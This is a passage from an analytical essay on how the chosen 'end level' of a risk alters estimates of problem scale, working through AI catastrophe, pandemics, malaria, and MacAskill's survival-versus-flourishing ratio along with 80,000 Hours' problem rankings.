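The answer does depend on how uncertain the difficulty is. If the range were a factor of a million instead of a thousand, still with $1 billion somewhere inside it, the chance would halve to 0.7%. Moorhouse mainly warns against ignoring this uncertainty. An advocate who is sure the safeguard needs $1.05 billion will conclude that the extra $100 million will make the difference, and value it at 6 units, over 70 times too much. Cotton-Barratt replied that a single guess can also be too pessimistic. An advocate who is sure the safeguard needs $5 billion will value the same money at nothing.

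The risk level that counts as "solved" cancels out when experts estimate the average fraction of the problem solved, but not when they estimate the chance of reaching that level, because changing the level changes which outcomes count as successes. Suppose a survey asks for the chance that doubling the budget solves the problem, and even a working safeguard leaves a 4% risk. If "solved" means zero risk, an expert will answer 0%, and multiplying 10 units by 0% assigns no value to funding that has some. The same expert would give a positive answer if "solved" meant reaching 4%.

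Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often makes the solution arrive sooner, rather than determining whether it is ever found. If the 6 percentage points of risk were spread evenly over the century, having the safeguard a year sooner would be worth about 0.06 units. If they all fell on the day somebody switched on the first superintelligent system, a year's gain would be worth 6 units or nothing, depending on whether the safeguard was ready in time. Moorhouse's model is closer to the second case, because it counts only solutions that arrive by a deadline.

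### How much money a problem can absorb

As the comparison of φ and ξ showed, two problems can benefit equally from the first additional money but differ in how far the risk can fall, and so in how much money they can use. Two versions of the running example illustrate this. In both, the world currently spends $10 million a year on the problem, and each doubling of spending removes half a percentage point of risk. The risk can fall no lower than 9% in one version and 5% in the other.

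| Extra spending per year | Gain if the risk can fall to 9% | Gain if the risk can fall to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.07 units | 0.07 units |
| $30 million | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| $1 billion | 1 unit | 3.3 units |
| $10.23 billion | 1 unit | 5 units |

A donor with a million dollars has no reason to prefer one problem to the other, but a foundation with a billion does, because the first problem can absorb at most $30 million. *Evaluation Frameworks* gives this as a reason to look at importance when comparing causes, because a more important cause probably has more room to do good.

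But only one of the three end levels, the irreducible remainder, measures that room. Measuring down to it gives scales of 1 unit and 5 units, which match the last row of the table. With an end level of zero, both problems have a scale of 10 units and appear to have the same room. With an accepted level of 9.5%, both have a scale of half a unit. A funder who treated that level as the limit would stop after one doubling, even though the next was worth just as much.

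Even the irreducible remainder can be too optimistic for the next few years. Charity Entrepreneurship finds that other limits usually stop charities from growing long before the size of the problem does. Its example is surgery, where a shortage of surgeons stops growth early. If talent, logistics and funding would halt a surgery charity before it had helped 20 million patients, it makes no difference whether 20 million or 200 million people need an operation. For AI risk, if there are only enough trained researchers to bring the probability down to 8% in the next five years, whether the floor is 5% or 1% doesn't affect a funder's plans for those years. Funders can pay to train more researchers, but training takes time. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests judging funding limits by what a field could plausibly raise in two to five years.

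The quantity a funder needs also depends on what the money buys. Wiblin illustrates this with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. While it was still testing and popularising the idea, the relevant figure was the one to two billion people whom cash transfers might eventually reach. Once the idea was well known, how poor the next recipient would be mattered more. Similarly, someone funding a new safety technique that every AI developer might adopt needs to know how much risk it could remove in total. Someone who pays for another round of a familiar test needs to know only how many percentage points of risk that round will remove, and doesn't have to specify the end level.

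## What the choice does to comparisons between problems

People who compare whole problems usually have no particular programme in mind. They rank the problems by scale, sometimes combined with a rough guess at solvability, so the choice of end level affects the comparison. It can make one problem look a hundred times larger than another, or only slightly larger, without changing their order.

### Surviving and flourishing

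*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares two ways to improve the long-run future: making humanity more likely to survive this century, and improving the future that follows if it does. "Surviving" here means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing, so losing control to an AI with worthless goals would count as a failure to survive even if nobody died.

"Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of that of the best feasible future. MacAskill places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of doing better is one in 10,000.

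Suppose that the chance of surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, figures close to MacAskill's own views.

- Solving non-survival raises the chance of a future worth 10% by 20 percentage points. The gain is 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value.
- Solving non-flourishing raises the value of the future from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives. The gain is 80% × 90%, or 72%.

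Non-flourishing is therefore 36 times as large a problem. If S is the chance of surviving and F is flourishing, the ratio is:

(S × (1 − F)) / (F × (1 − S))

It is above 1 whenever S is larger than F.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with the economist Phil Trammell, makes the comparison a second way. (Forethought is a research group that MacAskill set up in Oxford.) Raising survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.1% of the best feasible value, while raising flourishing from 10% to 11% adds 0.8%, so the ratio in this version is only 8.

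MacAskill and Trammell prefer the version that gives 36, because it matches Cotton-Barratt's formal statement of the three factors, in which scale is the value of removing a given proportion of a problem. Removing 1% of the survival problem takes 0.2 percentage points, while removing 1% of the flourishing problem takes 0.9, or 4.5 times as many. Multiplying 8 by 4.5 gives 36. Either ratio, 8 or 36, works if solvability is measured to match. With 36, solvability has to be the share of each problem that a dollar solves. Measuring it in percentage points per dollar would count the larger gap in flourishing twice.

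Both ratios depend heavily on the inputs. The table shows the 80% and 10% example alongside three pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

| Chance of surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for one percentage point of each | Ratio for the same proportion of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

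They settle on a ratio of around 100. Published estimates of the risk don't narrow the ratio much. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, the forum post that introduced the series, MacAskill cites Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century, and extinction estimates of 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong records. With flourishing at 10%, these give ratios of 47, 216 and 891. The last two are too high because extinction is only one way of failing to survive.

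### Moving the ceilings

The figure of 36 assumes that people could eliminate all the survival risk and raise flourishing to 100%. The next table changes those limits but keeps the starting values of 80% and 10%.

| Highest chance of surviving that people could reach | Highest flourishing they could reach | Gain from survival | Gain from flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
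| 90% | 100% | 1% | 72% | 72 |
| 100% | 50% | 2% | 32% | 16 |
| 90% | 50% | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| 100% | 12.5% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

In the second row, half of the survival risk is irreducible, which doubles the ratio. The last row uses 12.5%, a figure from MacAskill's argument in favour of flourishing. He argues that raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the survival risk. This shows how much room there is above 10%, but if 12.5% is the most that people could ever achieve, non-flourishing is no larger a problem than non-survival.

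The survival ceiling is probably easier to approach than the flourishing ceiling. Survival is already likely, and although it may never be certain, raising its chance to 99.9% would secure 99.5% of the available gain. A best feasible future is defined as one that humanity has about a one-in-10,000 chance of matching. Flourishing is an average over all the futures in which humanity survives, so raising it to 100% means making that rare outcome practically certain.

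Using the 99.99th percentile as the ceiling is also a choice. Suppose the future at the 99th percentile is half as good as the one at the 99.99th. If MacAskill had used the 99th as the ceiling, today's expected future would be worth 20% of the best instead of 10%, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16. The ratio per percentage point would also fall, from 8 to 4, because a percentage point of flourishing is a hundredth of whatever the ceiling is worth. So counting in percentage points avoids the choice of end level for a probability, but not for flourishing.

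MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse use less demanding standards elsewhere in the series. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the best feasible value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. Using the first standard as the ceiling lowers the ratio from 36 to 32, and using the second lowers it to 16. On these figures, flourishing is still the larger problem even with a much lower ceiling.

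### Whether anyone can do much about flourishing

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against this view, and gives it as the reason for saying only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and that these differences roughly cancel. If so, a hundredfold advantage in scale would make work on flourishing about a hundred times better than work on survival. Their conclusion is much more modest, which is sensible given how little they trust their guess about tractability.

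They expect slow progress for several reasons. Most people badly want to stay alive, so clear evidence of danger could prompt a lot of spending and political effort, but few people care as much about avoiding a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, while rights for AI systems and rules for settling space need legislation, and often treaties. Some of these questions may also arise so late in the development of AI that early work is irrelevant.

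MacAskill and Trammell point out that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, even to them, and now supports dozens of organisations. A reader replying to Forethought's newsletter doubted this precedent and asked whether anyone is safer as a result. That's a fair question, because the field's growth shows that it can use money and people, which is weaker evidence than a fall in the risk would be.

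Comparisons between problems also rely on the rule of thumb that solvability seldom varies by more than a hundredfold, and the ceiling matters here too. If people could only raise flourishing from 10% to 12.5%, they would solve less than 3% of the problem as MacAskill measures it. Over ten doublings of effort, that is about 0.3% per doubling, well below the 1% at the bottom of the usual range.

Other readers have been more enthusiastic. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* argues that extra effort should go to flourishing, because we lose most of the future's value if we fall short of a near-best future, and almost nobody works on preventing that. This supports the claims about scale and neglectedness, but someone could accept both and still doubt that much can be done.

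### Replies about survival

One commenter on MacAskill's forum post objected that the goal should be existential security, a lasting state of low risk, rather than just getting through this century. MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity has a 50% chance of lasting after this century, the gains of 2% and 72% fall to 1% and 36%, and the ratio is still 36.

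That is correct for work on this century's risk, but the commenter was proposing a different end level. If the goal is existential security, solving the survival problem means raising the chance of lasting from 40% (80% × 50%) to 100%, which is worth 6%. Flourishing is still worth 36%, so the ratio falls to 6. The two problems would be equal in scale if the chance of lasting after this century were 12.5%. MacAskill expects that chance to be much higher, and thinks the work that would raise it, such as helping people make wiser decisions, has more in common with work on flourishing.

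Another complication makes survival look less valuable. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but most of the risk is in the badly run world, where the future is worth little. Eliminating the risk therefore gains 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

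Another commenter suspected that the link runs the other way, because competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. If the riskier world is the one with flourishing at 19%, the ratio is about 20. MacAskill agreed with much of the history but doubted that it is strong evidence about a world with superintelligent AI.

MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. With flourishing at 10%, the ratio drops to 3 if the risk of catastrophe is 75% and to 1 if it is 90%. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* goes further and advises against focusing on flourishing when survival is unlikely, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. Scale alone does not support that advice. If the chance of surviving is 5% and flourishing is 1%, non-flourishing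 is still about five times as large a problem as catastrophe. The post also gives a better reason. Survivors would probably live in a strange world, perhaps after a coup or the collapse of civilisation, and it is hard to prepare for such a world now.

### How many points the end level can cost

Under 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring, counting only the removable share φ of a risk lowers its scale score by 2 × log10(1/φ). The score falls by 0.6 points if the removable share is 50%, 2 points if it is 10%, and 4 points if it is 1%.

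80,000 Hours treats a 4-point lead as reasonably reliable. An assessor could erase that lead by changing the end level alone only if the change removed 99% of the leading problem's scale and none of the other's, and both solvability scores stayed the same. If the assessor adjusted solvability to match, the end level would cancel out.

If the assessor counts only the removable part of both problems, the effect on the comparison depends on the ratio between their removable shares. A problem with a 1-point lead loses it only if the other problem's removable share is more than 3.2 times as large. The threshold is 10 times for a 2-point lead and 100 times for a 4-point lead. If the shares are equal, the lead doesn't change.

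When 80,000 Hours still published scores, it rated AI and factory farming about equally on neglectedness and solvability. According to a reply in the forum thread *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, the difference was in scale, which it rated 100 to 1,000 times greater for AI, a lead of 4 to 6 points. Even if all the harm from factory farming were removable, AI would still rank higher on scale unless less than 1% of its risk were removable, or less than 0.1% if the difference is 1,000-fold.

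Disagreement about the starting risk can matter more than disagreement about φ. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of the problem, gave a guess of around 10% for the existential risk from AI over a century, but reported that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. Going from 10% to 0.5% lowers the scale score by 2.6 points, and going from 10% to 50% raises it by 1.4. Two experts who put the risk at 0.5% and 50% would therefore be 4 points apart even if they agreed on how much of the risk is removable.

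A background rate lowers a problem's score by 2 points when it is 90% of the starting risk and by 4 points when it is 99%. If the background rate equals the starting risk, the scale is zero, which has no logarithm, so the problem can't be ranked.

### Four problems on one scale

The next table scores four problems in each of the three ways, using illustrative inputs. Each catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value and has an accepted level of 0.1% a century. Malaria's accepted level is zero, since many countries have already eliminated it.

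Comparing malaria with extinction risks requires converting its scale into the same units. 80,000 Hours treats curing cancer as equivalent to a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction, which is 0.1 units here. Malaria causes about a third as much ill-health as cancer, so eliminating it is worth 0.034 units. A scale of 10 units corresponds to 16 points.

| Problem | Starting risk per century | Removable share | Measured from zero | Measured from the accepted level | Removable part only |
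|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 10 units (16.0 points) | 9.9 units (16.0) | 2 units (14.6) |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 80% | 3 units (15.0) | 2.9 units (14.9) | 2.4 units (14.8) |
| Malaria | Already happening | 90% | 0.034 units (11.1) | 0.034 units (11.1) | 0.031 units (11.0) |
| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.0001 units (6.0) | 0 units (no score) | 0.00009 units (5.9) |

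Measuring from the accepted level hardly changes the scores for AI or pandemics, and the order stays the same. The asteroid loses its score because its starting risk is a thousand times lower than the accepted level. The pandemic would fall behind malaria only if the accepted level were above 2.96%, which is almost the whole starting risk and a level few people would call normal.

Counting only the removable part puts the pandemic ahead of AI, because the example assumes that people could remove four fifths of the pandemic risk but only one fifth of the AI risk. The pandemic would rank higher at any removable share for AI below 24%. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives some support for assuming a difference. It describes pandemics as "an unusually solvable problem" because governments could look for new diseases in waste water, stockpile better protective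 equipment and sterilise indoor air with ultraviolet light, whereas it reports radical disagreement about what people need to do about AI. But this disagreement is weak evidence that most of the AI risk cannot be removed, and nobody has measured either share.

The reversal is also small. AI leads by 1 point when the assessor measures from zero, and the pandemic leads by 0.2 points when the assessor counts only the removable part. If the two problems are equally neglected and equally solvable, 80,000 Hours would consider either result close.

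Malaria stays third throughout. It would overtake AI in the last column only if AI's removable share were about 0.3% or less. Its position depends much more on the exchange rate between healthy years and the risk of extinction, which 80,000 Hours calls extremely uncertain. It also depends on later risk: if a catastrophe destroyed only 10 units because others would soon have followed, AI, pandemics and asteroids would each lose 2 points and malaria would lose none.

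### Using different end levels for different problems

An assessor who collects estimates from specialists can easily end up with estimates that measure different things. Someone who worries about AI may estimate the whole risk, while a public health expert estimates only the part of the pandemic risk that known measures could prevent. With the figures in the table, AI then has a scale of 10 units and the pandemic 2.4, which makes AI 4.2 times as large.

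The size of the error depends on what the assessor meant to compare. Measured from zero, AI is 3.3 times as large as the pandemic, so the mixed figure is only 25% too high, an error of 0.2 points. If only the removable parts are compared, AI is 0.83 times as large, so the mixed figure is five times too high, an error of 1.4 points, and wrongly ranks AI first.

The opposite mixture makes the pandemic risk look too large. If the assessor counts only the removable part of AI risk but all of the pandemic risk, the pandemic risk appears 1.5 times as large as AI risk. It would be 1.2 times as large if the assessor counted only the removable part of both risks, and 0.3 times as large if the assessor counted all of both.

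In general, a problem whose scale counts the whole risk looks larger by a factor of 1/φ next to one whose scale counts only the removable part. If an assessor used the first method for one risk and the second for an identical risk, their scores would differ by 4 points if only 1% of each risk could be removed.

80,000 Hours' own rubric mixes the two in this way: its 16-point example eliminates two risks, while its 4-point example only finds the dangerous asteroids. Eliminating the asteroid risk in the table would earn 6 points, so if 80,000 Hours had the same starting risk in mind, its 4 points imply that finding the asteroids removes a tenth of the danger. Scoring both examples as full elimination would narrow the gap from 12 points to 10, which is still wide enough that the inconsistency is harmless.

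### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems in 2026

80,000 Hours no longer publishes numerical scores. Its website director explained in the forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the calculations behind the scores had not really driven the organisation's views, and that the numbers gave a false impression of precision. The director now starts from the previous list, surveys staff and outside advisers, and then makes a judgement. The three factors still strongly influence the result.

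80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a single ranking in place of separate categories and added the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. As of 2026, the organization describes three problems as nearly tied for first: AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics.

Emerging issues, such as the moral status of digital minds, come next. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank below them. 80,000 Hours says it is fairly sure the exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

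Readers of a ranking without scores cannot check which end level the staff and advisers had in mind, or whether they all used the same one. A difference of 0.6 points could change the order of three nearly tied problems, but differences in neglectedness could easily outweigh it. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while only tens work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. On the old rubric, that would give concentration of power an advantage of roughly 2 to 4 points.

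Values and expectations about AI can move problems much further up or down the list. 80,000 Hours says factory farming and global health would rank higher if it gave up its focus on future generations and catastrophic risks, its openness to very uncertain work, and its belief that AI may soon transform the world. If it also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first.
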